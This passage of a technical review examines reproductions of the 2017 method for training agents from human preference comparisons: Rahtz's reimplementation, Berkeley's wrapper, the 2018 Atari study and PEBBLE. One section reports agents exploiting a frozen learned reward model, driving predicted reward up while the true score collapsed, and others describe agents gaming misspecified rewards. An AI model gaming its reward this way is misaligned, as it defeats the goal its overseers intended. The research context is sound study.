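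Fixing a dropout bug caused a stranger failure. The reward model compares two clips by processing each with the same weights. During a final cleanup, Rahtz discovered that his dropout code switched off different units for each clip, so the two clips went through slightly different networks. When he corrected this, training stopped working completely, even though the prediction accuracy looked exactly the same as before.

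He doesn't explain why the correction did so much damage. The mistake may have been useful. When dropout leaves the same units active for both clips, two identical clips always get the same score. With different units, their scores differ at random, which adds noise to every comparison during training. This noise could change how the model distributes reward over the frames of a clip without changing which clip scores higher. Christiano and colleagues report using dropout but don't say whether both clips shared the same units.

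These failures suggest that held-out accuracy is a poor test of a reward model. It can identify a model that has learned nothing, but a model with high accuracy may still be useless for training an agent. Rahtz recommends logging everything measurable. For this family of algorithms, he found that the randomness of the agent's actions was a much more sensitive sign of progress than its score. He missed another bug, in how his program divided work between threads, for several months because he ignored a slow decline in frames per second.

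Because the reward model trains alongside the agent, the amount of reward-model training per step of play depends on the computer. On their hardware, Christiano and colleagues typically processed one label for every ten steps the agent took. The same code will give a different ratio on a machine with a faster graphics card or a slower processor, so using the same settings isn't enough to reproduce the ratio unless the program enforces it.

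Two people who both report results on Pong may have trained their agents on games of different difficulty. In OpenAI Gym, environments whose names end in "v0" ignore the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one, while those ending in "v4" don't.

### One success in three

Near the end of the project, when Rahtz thought that everything basically worked, he started writing automatic tests and couldn't train an agent in the moving-dot environment. This was his simplest environment, and the labels came from an oracle that never makes mistakes. He then ran three copies of the job that had originally succeeded, and only one learned the task.

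Three runs are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate is one in three, someone who tries the code once has a two-in-three chance of concluding that it is broken, and someone who tries three seeds has about a 30% chance of seeing only failures. A developer who keeps adjusting settings until a run succeeds may also credit the last adjustment for a success that came from a lucky seed.

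The same problem affects Rahtz's evidence about which parts of the method are unnecessary. He preferred random queries because early experiments suggested they made success more likely, but he doesn't report how many runs he compared, and outcomes vary so much that a handful of runs could easily mislead. His finding is credible mainly because it agrees with the 2017 ablations, which averaged several runs.

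Rahtz expected the project to take three months, which he considered a pessimistic estimate, but it took eight. Some of the delay came from other things in his life, but much of it was debugging. Getting the method to work on the supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first implementation. A run could last ten hours, so he couldn't test every idea as it occurred to him. He made more progress once he began thinking through possible causes for up to an hour, and sometimes several days, before starting another run.

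Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, $650 of it on Google's cloud service and $200 on FloydHub. This included 442 GPU hours and 7,700 CPU core-hours. He also used 1,500 hours on his university's cluster for free. Christiano and colleagues estimated a cost of $25 for one Atari agent, so $850 would have paid for 34 of their runs. By Rahtz's figures, training Pong once cost about $5, and three seeds cost about $15. He therefore spent nearly all the money on finding out how to make the method work. A paper that reports only the cost of its final runs omits this expense.

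### What the 10% assumption means

Rahtz left out some parts of the method, most of them because they seemed unnecessary. He left out the allowance for random answers because he couldn't work out how to implement it. Christiano and colleagues explain it in two sentences, without a formula, as something they do "rather than applying a softmax directly", where the softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula. Rahtz wrote that he could see no way of doing this that would affect the gradients, which determine how training changes the network, so he used the plain Bradley-Terry formula.

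There are several ways to turn the sentence into code, and they have very different effects. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the segment the person chose, and let $x$ be the log-odds of that choice, which is the summed reward of the chosen segment minus that of the other. The derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ measures how hard a single label pulls on the model. Because $dp/dx = p(1-p)$, the plain loss gives

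$$L = -\log p, \qquad -\frac{dL}{dx} = 1 - p$$

A positive value means training moves the model toward the person's choice. The further the model's prediction is from the label, the larger the value, up to a maximum of 1.

A programmer might first try to include the random answers in the loss, as 90% of the plain loss plus a constant for the 10% of answers that are random. The constant has no derivative, so the only effect is to make each label's gradient 10% smaller. Common optimizers adjust their steps to the typical size of the gradient, so they largely cancel a change that affects all labels equally. Rahtz doesn't describe the versions he considered, but this one would explain his remark.

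Another way is to mix the random answers into the prediction. The person picks the chosen segment with probability $0.9p + 0.05$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that:

$$L = -\log(0.9p + 0.05), \qquad -\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.05}\,(1-p)$$

A third way is to leave the prediction alone and soften the label. If $y$ is 1 for the chosen segment and 0 for the other, replacing $y$ with $0.9y + 0.05$ turns the label $(1, 0)$ into $(0.95, 0.05)$:

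$$L = -0.95\log p - 0.05\log(1-p), \qquad -\frac{dL}{dx} = 0.95 - p$$

The mixed prediction and the softened label use the same two numbers, 0.9 and 0.05, and look like two ways of writing the same idea. The strength of the pull shows that they are not:

| Model's probability for the chosen segment | Plain loss | Mixed prediction | Softened label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
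| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Suppose the model assigns a probability of only $p = 0.01$ to the segment the person chose. The person may have a reason that the model hasn't learned, or may have pressed the wrong key. Under the plain loss, this label pulls with a strength of 0.99, and softening the label barely changes that. The mixed prediction reduces the strength to 0.15.

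The drop comes from the fraction in the formula for the mixed prediction, which is the probability, given the model's current prediction, that the answer was a real judgment. A real judgment in favor of this segment has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, while a random answer in its favor has a probability of 0.05. The label is therefore about 15% likely to be real by the model's estimate ($0.009/0.059$), and its effect on the model shrinks accordingly. Softened labels instead pull the model back whenever its confidence in a label exceeds 95%. This keeps the gap between the two sums from growing beyond about 2.9, but it barely reduces the effect of a label that is probably wrong. The *B-Pref* benchmark later tested this kind of softening against simulated errors.

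Christiano and colleagues almost certainly meant the mixed prediction, because they describe the allowance as a change to the softmax that keeps the predicted chance of an error from falling toward zero, which softened labels don't do.

A programmer who picked the wrong version might not notice, because the mixed prediction and the softened label produce equally large gradients at $p = 0.5$, where an untrained model starts. They differ only when the model makes a confident prediction and a label contradicts it. A drawback of the mixed prediction is that it discounts correct labels along with mistaken ones. When an agent reaches a new situation and the reward model is confidently wrong about it, each correct label produces a gradient only about 15% as large as it would under the plain loss, so the model takes longer to change.

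We can learn very little about the allowance's value from Rahtz's success without it. Two of his three tasks used oracle labels, which contain no random answers to allow for. In the third, he labeled clips of a behavior he had chosen himself and knew well, so he probably made few mistakes.

### The Berkeley refactoring

Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to use Rahtz's code in their own experiments, but he had written it for his three tasks, with a fixed list of environments and a particular version of A2C built in. Cody Wild did most of the reorganization in spring 2020. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, the Berkeley repository dates from November 2019 and was last updated in July 2021.

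Wild's version implements the method as a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its environment. The wrapper collects frames from the environment, cuts them into segments, and sends these to one process that gathers preferences and another that trains the reward model. At each step, it replaces the environment's reward with the reward model's. The agent interacts with the wrapper as it would with an ordinary environment, so researchers can use the method with any algorithm written for Gym and any task that can supply pixels. They can also start from an agent already trained by reinforcement learning or imitation.

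The reorganized code also lets researchers run the parts of the method separately. They can collect and save preferences, train a reward model on saved preferences, or train an agent on a finished reward model without updating that model. They can then score the agent with the environment's own reward. Keeping the reward model fixed made it practical to test whether the model alone is enough to train a new agent. The Center's researchers later supported such tests in a shared library called *imitation*.

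The wrapper supplies a reward only once, when the agent takes a step, so an off-policy algorithm would keep learning from outdated rewards unless someone added a step to recompute them, as PEBBLE does.

The Berkeley version came with no new results on the original tasks and inherited all of Rahtz's omissions, so it is not a second reproduction. Rahtz has since linked his remark about the 10% allowance to issue 8 in his repository, but the Berkeley documentation still has the remark without the link. The wrapper also uses oracle labels unless the user asks for human ones, so a researcher who kept the default settings would have been running a simplified version of the 2017 method without human labels.

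## The original laboratories return to Atari in 2018

OpenAI and DeepMind ran the next large test of the Atari results themselves, in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. Three of the six researchers (Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei) had also co-written the 2017 paper, so the study can't show whether the published description is enough to rebuild the method. But the team replaced the learning algorithm, so the study is a useful test of how much the 2017 results depended on the original one.

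The team's main aim was to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons, not to check the 2017 results. First, an agent that explores badly produces clips that give a labeler little to judge. Second, each comparison carries little information, so a person supplies only a few hundred bits per hour. To address these weaknesses, the team added demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert game tester playing.

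Only the runs in which agents learned from oracle labels without demonstrations repeat the 2017 experiment. The agents trained on contractors' labels all had demonstrations as well, so the study does not retest whether agents can learn an Atari game from human comparisons alone.

### A different learner

The 2017 team had avoided off-policy algorithms because stored rewards go out of date. Ibarz and colleagues instead used an improved version of DQN, an off-policy algorithm that learns to predict the return that follows each possible action and nearly always takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns from a replay buffer of up to a million past steps, stored without rewards. Whenever the algorithm draws a batch of these steps, the current reward model computes their rewards. PEBBLE later used a similar remedy.

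The reward model has the same layers as in 2017 and also compares 25-step clips. It is a single network instead of an ensemble of three, and it trains on all the labels instead of only the latest 3,000. The team stopped using ensemble disagreement to choose queries because it worked no better than random selection and slowed the reward model's updates, but they give no scores for the comparison.

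Two details would have helped earlier reimplementers. The appendix gives the formula for the 10% allowance for random answers, which confirms that the allowance belongs in the prediction, not the label. The program also trains the reward model by a fixed amount on any computer. After every 100,000 agent steps, the reward model trains on 6,250 batches of 16 labeled pairs, or one pair per step, which is about ten times the typical amount in 2017.

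Agents with demonstrations used DQfD, the algorithm from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). Before playing at all, the agent trains on the recordings with an extra loss that favors the expert's choices:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[Q(o,a) + m(a)\right] - Q(o,a_E)$$

Here $Q(o,a)$ is the predicted return of action $a$ after observation $o$, $a_E$ is the expert's action, and $m(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other. If the agent predicts 2.0 for the expert's action and 1.5 for the best alternative, the loss is $2.5 - 2.0 = 0.5$. The loss reaches zero once the predicted return of the expert's action is at least 1 higher than that of any other action. The recordings stay in the replay buffer, so this loss favors the expert's actions throughout the run.

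In some runs, the demonstrations also supplied labels. The program paired each clip in the first batch of queries with a random clip from the expert's demonstrations and automatically labeled the expert's clip as better. A batch of 500 pairs contains 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels.

### The experiments

The team used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns points.

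| Setup | Demonstrations | Labels | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | yes | none | 3 |
| Preferences only | no | 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 from the oracle | 3 |
| Demonstrations and preferences | yes | the same four amounts from the oracle | 3 |
| The same with automatic labels | yes | the same, plus the automatic labels | 3 |
| Demonstrations and human preferences | yes | 6,800 or 3,400 from contractors | 1 |

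Each run lasted 50 million agent steps, on games altered in much the same way as in 2017.

The appendix lists these approximate scores, all from agents with oracle labels or the true reward:

| Game | 2017 method, 5,500 labels | DQN, preferences only, 6,800 labels | DQfD, 6,800 labels plus automatic ones | DQfD with the true reward | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
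| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | – | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

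### What happened to the 2017 results

The central Atari claim, that an agent can learn from a few thousand comparisons without seeing the score, still held with a new reinforcement learning algorithm, but the agents did well on different games. Scores were almost the same on Pong and close on Seaquest, much better on Breakout and Enduro, and much worse on BeamRider and Qbert. Ibarz and colleagues call the overall success comparable and attribute the differences to the reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the number of labels and the training of the reward model also changed, so the algorithm may not account for all of the differences.

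Enduro is the most informative case. In 2017, agents learned this game from human labels but not from the oracle's. With DQN in 2018, oracle labels were enough to reach a score of 1,600. The oracle's labels had probably contained enough information in 2017 too, and the human labels worked better because they made up for an algorithm that explored this game badly.

The learner, DQfD, probably explains much of the decline on BeamRider. The 2017 agent scored about 10,000 when trained from comparisons, nearly twice DQfD's score with the true reward.

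In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported that their Seaquest agent eventually came near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it scored only about 1,200. DQfD reached 12,400 with demonstrations and the true reward, so "near the level of reinforcement learning" probably meant near a weak baseline. In all the 2018 setups, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because the extra time to shoot enemies outweighed the small penalty for the end of the game. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the game awards for bringing a full load of divers to the surface. A label is the same whether one clip beats another by 11 points to 10 or by 100 to 10, so the reward model can learn the size of the gap only from chains of comparisons with clips that fall in between.

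More labels did not reliably help. When the number of labels doubled from 3,400, the score of DQN without demonstrations fell from 4,000 to 3,000 on BeamRider and from 7,800 to 5,800 on Qbert. With three runs per setting, these drops and other differences of that size in the table could easily be due to chance.

### What demonstrations added

With preferences alone, the agent never scored better than a random player on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Hero it did no better with more labels. Points are so rare in the first two games that both clips in a comparison usually earn nothing, and the oracle can only declare a tie. The 2017 team had not tried any game like these two, so the failures don't contradict their results, but they do limit how far their claim extends.

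Demonstrations got the agent past this obstacle in all three games. They also helped on Qbert, where an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Using a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them.

Imitation alone usually did poorly. Adding preferences improved the results in every game except Private Eye, where it made them much worse unless the program also generated labels from the demonstrations.

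Demonstrations hurt performance on Enduro because the trained agents were already better than the expert, and the extra loss kept pulling them back toward the expert's level. When the team phased out this loss, Enduro improved but Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse. Demonstrations also made the system fragile. In one case, the program accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own frames, and results fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

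Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman on two games, Pong and Enduro. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced a rival method, reports that the agents beat the best demonstration in three of nine games. The third is Breakout, where the agent scored 85 points and the best demonstration 79. The paper gives the number of labels as only 3,400, but the scores come from runs with 6,800.

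A conference reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper suspected that the oracle was simply helping the agent relearn the game's reward, and argued that the agents should therefore be compared with DQfD trained on the true reward. The agents beat DQfD on Pong and Private Eye and reached 60% to 80% of its score on four other games, but only about a third on Hero, a quarter on Breakout and 4% on Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues consider this comparison unfair to their agents because the labels covered less than 1% of the agents' experience.

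### Contractors against the oracle

The contractors had no experience with reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, were to judge only what they could see in the clips. When both sets of labels were combined with demonstrations, the contractors' labels gave better results than the oracle's on BeamRider, clearly worse results on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results on the other five games. One of those five was Qbert, where the 2017 agent trained on human labels had never beaten the first level.

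The team considered two explanations for the gap, that contractors made mistakes or that they wanted something other than a high score. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the contractors' labels were mistaken. To test the effect of such mistakes, they corrupted oracle labels at various rates and retrained the agents. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

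Random mistakes of this size therefore can't explain much of the gap on Breakout and Pong. The reward model also makes an allowance for random answers that corresponds to 5% wrong labels. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they told a mistake from a deliberate preference that disagreed with the score, which makes the 5% to 10% figure hard to interpret. Other labelers can be much less accurate. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, crowd workers compared videos of whole games, and the most common of six answers agreed with the score on only 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game.

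The second explanation fits Breakout and Pong better. By plotting the learned reward against the game's score, the team found that the contractors' labels had taught a different goal in the three games with a clear gap:

- In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.
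- In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which cost no points in the game, and the agent became passive.

The contractors may not be entirely to blame for Breakout. The game's 2017 guide for labelers put "hit the ball with the paddle" before breaking blocks, whereas the Pong guide put scoring first. If the 2018 contractors received the same Breakout guide, they were partly following instructions.

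Labelers may also have tried to encourage exploration. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading for a particular place, but agents trained on the resulting rewards got stuck repeating fruitless behavior. Rewarding progress in this way had helped on Enduro in 2017, and the team think it probably helped on BeamRider.

On Qbert, the reward model did not learn small differences from the contractors' labels, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip. This supports the 2017 suspicion that short clips of the game are hard to judge. Over 1,000 steps, however, the learned reward followed the score well. The oracle has the opposite weakness on Enduro, where a single point can decide its label for two nearly identical clips. The reward model never learned to predict many of those labels, but it learned to penalize crashes, and the agent played well.

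The comparison between the oracle and the contractors is uneven. The oracle labeled new clips every 100,000 steps, while the contractors labeled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. An agent with human labels could therefore exploit a mistake in its reward for about twelve times as long before anyone saw the result. The team didn't test an oracle on the contractors' schedule, which would have shown how much this mattered. The plots of learned reward against score also favor the oracle, since they show the best of its three runs with automatic labels next to the contractors' only run. Twelve rounds of training took six hours, so a run of 500 rounds would take more than ten days, which helps explain why there was only one.

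### Agents that exploited a frozen reward model

The team also took the reward model from the best oracle-labeled run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward model's predictions rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

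This is a harder test than the 2017 experiment that produced the endless Pong rallies, where the reward model had been trained on hardly any competent play. The frozen reward models of 2018 were trained on labels from an entire successful run, yet new agents still found behavior that those labels didn't cover. This happened partly because the models matched the score better over long stretches than over short ones, and in some games an agent can exploit a slightly mistimed reward.

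While labeling continued, scores still sometimes fell temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that continued feedback effectively prevents the problem in Atari. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites the Atari work as a sign that agents can be kept from gaming a learned reward, but also reprints one of the collapsing score curves and says the problem may be the approach's greatest weakness.

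## PEBBLE and its rebuilt version of the 2017 method

Ibarz and colleagues used an expert's recordings to get Atari agents past the early stage of training, when labelers have little to judge in the agents' behavior. Such recordings are hard to get for many tasks, and a robot with an unfamiliar body may have no expert to record. In PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021, the agent explores by itself before anyone labels anything. It then learns with an off-policy algorithm, which the 2017 team had avoided. Lee's group also rebuilt the 2017 method as a baseline, and their version did worse than the original paper would suggest.

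### Exploring before the first label

Christiano and colleagues spent a quarter of their robot labels on the behavior of an untrained agent. PEBBLE's agent instead trains first for 10,000 steps on a reward that has nothing to do with the task. This reward is higher in states unlike those the agent has already visited, where a state is a list of readings such as joint angles and velocities. The aim is to raise the entropy of the visited states,

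$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

which is large when the visits are spread widely. Here $p(s)$ is the density of visits around the state $s$. There is no practical way to compute this density exactly for a robot with dozens of readings, but it can be estimated from distances. Suppose the agent has stored $N$ states, and $d$ is the distance from $s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among them. A ball of radius $d$ around $s$ then contains about $k$ of the $N$ states. If states have $D$ dimensions and $c$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1,

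$$p(s) \approx \frac{k}{N c\, d^D}, \qquad -\log p(s) \approx D \log d + \log\frac{Nc}{k}$$

The last term is the same for every state, and $D$ only changes the scale. Dropping both leaves the reward that PEBBLE uses, where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbor of the current state $s_t$:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

A robot that lies still stays close to states it has stored many times. If the distance to the $k$-th neighbor is 0.1, the reward is −2.3. If the robot rolls over into an unfamiliar position where that distance is 2, the reward is 0.7. The reward for that position falls as the robot returns to it, because the stored neighbors get closer, so the robot has to keep finding new positions.

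The exploration phase lasts 10,000 steps, or only ten 1,000-step episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite, and Lee and colleagues include these steps in their learning curves. The agent can't walk by the end of the phase, but it moves in more varied ways than an agent that acts at random, so the first clips are more likely to differ in ways a labeler can judge.

### Asking about the pairs the model can't call

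After exploring, the agent alternates between labeling sessions and ordinary training. In each session, the program draws a large batch of random pairs and uses the reward model to compute $P$, the probability that the first segment wins. It then requests labels for the pairs with the highest entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}(P) = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$$

which measures how undecided the prediction is. At $P = 0.5$ the entropy is 0.69, its maximum, and at $P = 0.95$ it is only 0.20.

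PEBBLE's entropy rule can select different pairs from the 2017 rule, which chose pairs the reward models disagreed on. If all three models predict 0.5 for a pair, they agree, so the 2017 rule ranks it lowest, while PEBBLE's rule ranks it highest. The models may predict 0.5 because they haven't learned enough to tell the segments apart, in which case a label is valuable, or because the segments are about equally good. In the second case, an oracle still picks a segment by a tiny difference in reward, but a person would call it a tie or guess. The entropy rule may therefore work better with an oracle than with people, which an experiment with only oracle labels can't show.

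### Rewriting the agent's memory

PEBBLE's learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC). One part, the critic, learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The other part, the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates, and SAC adds a bonus for keeping those choices varied. For a step stored in the replay buffer, the critic's loss is

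$$L_Q = \left(Q(s_t,a_t) - \hat r_t - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right)^2$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the learned reward and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state, including the bonus. Training therefore pulls the estimate for an action toward its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

Outdated values of $\hat r_t$ make this unstable. Suppose the buffer contains two nearly identical steps, one stored when the reward model gave −0.2 and the other when it gave 0.8. The critic can't fit both and settles near 0.3, a reward that neither version of the model would give. The mixture changes as new steps enter the buffer, so the critic's target drifts even while the reward model stays the same. The errors also accumulate, because $V$ depends on the critic's own estimates for later steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 in every reward adds up to an error of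 10 in the estimated return.

PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes, so the critic learns from a single version of the reward at a time. The critic still has to adjust to new values after each labeling session, and if an update makes the reward model worse, relabeling gives every step in the buffer a worse reward.

Ibarz and colleagues had already used a similar remedy, but in PEBBLE it also lets SAC learn the task from the steps collected during the exploration phase. Those steps are stored with the exploration reward, which is useless for the task, until the program replaces it with the learned reward. An on-policy algorithm would have discarded these steps.

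Recomputing the rewards adds little computation because the reward model changes only a few times. In *B-Pref*, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published later in 2021, PEBBLE receives 2,000 labels in ten sessions of 200. The sessions are 20,000 steps apart on the Walker task and 30,000 on Quadruped, so the labels run out after roughly 200,000 or 300,000 steps. Any later training uses a frozen reward model. Christiano and colleagues had found that agents can behave bizarrely when the labels stop too early. In that experiment, however, they collected all the labels before the agent had learned anything, while PEBBLE's last labels cover behavior that is already fairly competent.

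### Results with oracle labels

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. They gave it 400, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels and compared it with SAC trained directly on the ground-truth reward, keeping SAC's usual settings. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC on all three tasks. They averaged the results over ten runs, twice as many as for the 2017 robot tasks.

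PEBBLE also matched SAC's success rate on six Meta-world tasks, in which a robot arm has to manipulate an object. These required much larger budgets:

| Meta-world tasks | Oracle labels | Labeling time at four seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 3 to 11 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | 28 or 56 hours |

The times in the right-hand column are based on the contractors' labeling pace in 2017. At that pace, ten runs with 50,000 labels each would take one person more than three weeks of nonstop labeling, so experiments on this scale depended on an oracle.

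The oracle also had an advantage over a person on these tasks. Meta-world's programmed rewards are dense, which means they rise as the arm nears the object and then as the object nears its goal. The oracle can therefore prefer one failed attempt to another because the gripper ended slightly closer to the drawer handle. A person would have to notice that difference in a short clip and care about it. The results are good evidence that PEBBLE can recover a helpful reward from comparisons, but weaker evidence that people could teach the same skills with the same number of labels.

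PEBBLE reduces the number of labels and training steps needed, but not the share of the agent's behavior that someone has to review. On the locomotion tasks, each segment lasts 50 steps, so 1,400 pairs contain up to 140,000 steps, or 14% of a million-step run. The share was about 0.55% for the 2017 Atari agents. PEBBLE's share is larger mainly because SAC needs far fewer steps to learn.

### Which parts mattered

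The ablations used Quadruped, a four-legged robot and the hardest of the three locomotion tasks to control. Relabeling made a large difference. Adding exploration as well made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return. Lee and colleagues think exploration helps because diverse clips lead to a better-shaped reward. Alternatively, SAC may benefit from having the exploratory steps in its buffer, regardless of the labels. An experiment could separate these explanations by deleting those steps after the first labeling session.

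On Quadruped, choosing queries by entropy or ensemble disagreement worked better than choosing them at random, but neither rule helped on Walker or Cheetah. Careful selection may matter only when a task is hard and labels are scarce, which could explain why Christiano and colleagues, Rahtz, and Ibarz and colleagues all saw so little benefit from disagreement. But the 2018 Atari games were not easy, so task difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

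The group also varied the length of the segments. Longer segments gave better results than single steps, in line with the 2017 ablation.

All of these ablations used oracle labels, and only the query-selection ablation included tasks other than Quadruped. Relabeling has the strongest support, because the harm from outdated rewards comes from how SAC works and doesn't depend on anything specific to Quadruped.

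### Rebuilding the 2017 method on PPO

Lee's group named their version of the 2017 method Preference PPO. It learns with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. Like the original, it uses three reward models and requests labels for the pairs on which they disagree most. The group gave it 1,400 or 2,100 labels, at least as many as PEBBLE received, to avoid putting it at a disadvantage.

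On the three locomotion tasks, Preference PPO failed to match PPO trained on the ground-truth reward, even in eventual performance, which the graphs mark for each method. On the six Meta-world tasks, it did worse than PEBBLE.

This looks like a conflict with the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues reported near-parity with ordinary reinforcement learning at only 700 labels. But the two experiments have little in common beyond the basic training loop:

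| | 2017 robot experiments | Preference PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | eight from OpenAI Gym, with altered rewards and endings | three from the DeepMind Control Suite, six from Meta-world |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO | PPO |
| Standard of comparison | TRPO on the true reward | PPO on the true reward |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for Swimmer) | 0 |
| Reward model | two layers of 64 units | three layers of 256 units |
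| Scale of the learned reward | rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | bounded between −1 and 1 |
| Protection against overfitting | adaptive L2 penalty, held-back labels | none described |
| Random answers | 10% allowance | none in the standard loss |
| Labeling rate | falls during training | constant |

Some entries in the right-hand column come from *B-Pref*, which describes the baseline more fully. Lee and colleagues had also retuned the baseline for that paper, so individual numbers may differ slightly from those behind the PEBBLE graphs.

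Of these differences, the entropy bonus is a natural one to suspect, because it was the only TRPO setting that the 2017 team retuned. A bonus of zero can work well for PPO when the reward is fixed but hamper it when the reward changes during training. The agent may settle on a narrow set of actions while the reward model is still poor, then struggle to change its behavior when the model improves. Nobody has reported trying Preference PPO with the bonus restored, so this remains a guess.

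The missing L2 penalty could also matter, because a network with three layers of 256 units can easily memorize 1,400 labels. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues list L2 regularization among techniques for future study, which suggests that their reward models did not use it. But PEBBLE's reward models had the same design and worked well, so overfitting would have to hurt PPO more than SAC to explain the result.

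The labeling rate seems a less likely cause. *B-Pref* tested falling, constant and rising rates and found that varying the rate brought no big gain on most tasks. It also tested softened labels, which it treats as the 2017 method's allowance for random answers, and found only a marginal benefit. But both tests used PEBBLE, and the constant rate might harm an agent that learns as slowly as Preference PPO more.

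The tasks may account for much of the gap. Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped resemble the 2017 Cheetah, Walker and Ant but are different simulations with different rewards. In the Gym tasks, the reward for running keeps growing with speed. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and stops rising once the robot reaches a target speed. One of these reward functions may be easier for a reward model to learn or for an agent to optimize.

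The standard of comparison also changed. "Matching reinforcement learning" means matching the algorithm used as the upper bound, which is easier when that algorithm is weak, as it probably was on Seaquest in 2017. If PPO comes closer to the best achievable performance on the DeepMind tasks than TRPO did on the Gym tasks, Preference PPO had to meet a higher standard.

### Why the conflict is only apparent

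The 2017 claim concerned eight tasks, and Preference PPO never ran on any of them, so its failure neither contradicts nor supports that claim. The failure should lower confidence in the broader claim that the 2017 recipe works on new robot tasks without much retuning, though the evidence is limited because Lee's group changed both the recipe and the tasks.

Testing Preference PPO first on the original altered Gym tasks would have been much more informative. If it had reproduced near-parity there, its later failure would clearly have had something to do with the new tasks. A failure on the Gym tasks too would have cast doubt on the reimplementation or the 2017 claim.

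It also matters who did the tuning, because a group has more reason to find good settings for its own method than for a rival. Even in good faith, PEBBLE's inventors may look for a bug when it fails but accept a poor result from the baseline because they expected one. Giving Preference PPO extra labels removes one possible source of unfairness, but it can still perform badly if its settings are poorly chosen. Lee and colleagues did more for the baseline in *B-Pref*, where they tuned every algorithm separately for each task. For Meta-world, they chose Preference PPO's labeling interval from four values and its number of queries per session from five.

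Others can check the results using the public code, which includes scripts for PEBBLE, Preference PPO, and the SAC and PPO agents that learn from the ground-truth reward. The Meta-world experiments may be harder to rerun, because Lee and colleagues still promise in their guide to the code to add the full settings for those tasks "soon".

Even if Preference PPO is a fair version of the 2017 method, PEBBLE's better results don't show which of its ideas was responsible. The two methods differ in their learning algorithm, in how they choose queries and in whether the agent explores first. Query selection probably matters least, because disagreement and entropy both beat random selection on Quadruped. When Lee and colleagues added exploration to Preference PPO, it did better on Walker and Quadruped. PPO can't reuse the exploratory steps, so the improvement must have come from more informative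 early labels or from a better starting policy. This suggests that the 2017 method was weak partly because its first queries were uninformative, and that someone who prefers an on-policy algorithm can fix this without adopting the rest of PEBBLE.

### Behaviors taught by the researchers

The experiments with human labels were much smaller. The authors themselves compared one-second clips, and no behavior took more than an hour of their time:

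| Behavior | Queries |
|---|---|
| Cart spins its pole like a windmill | 50 |
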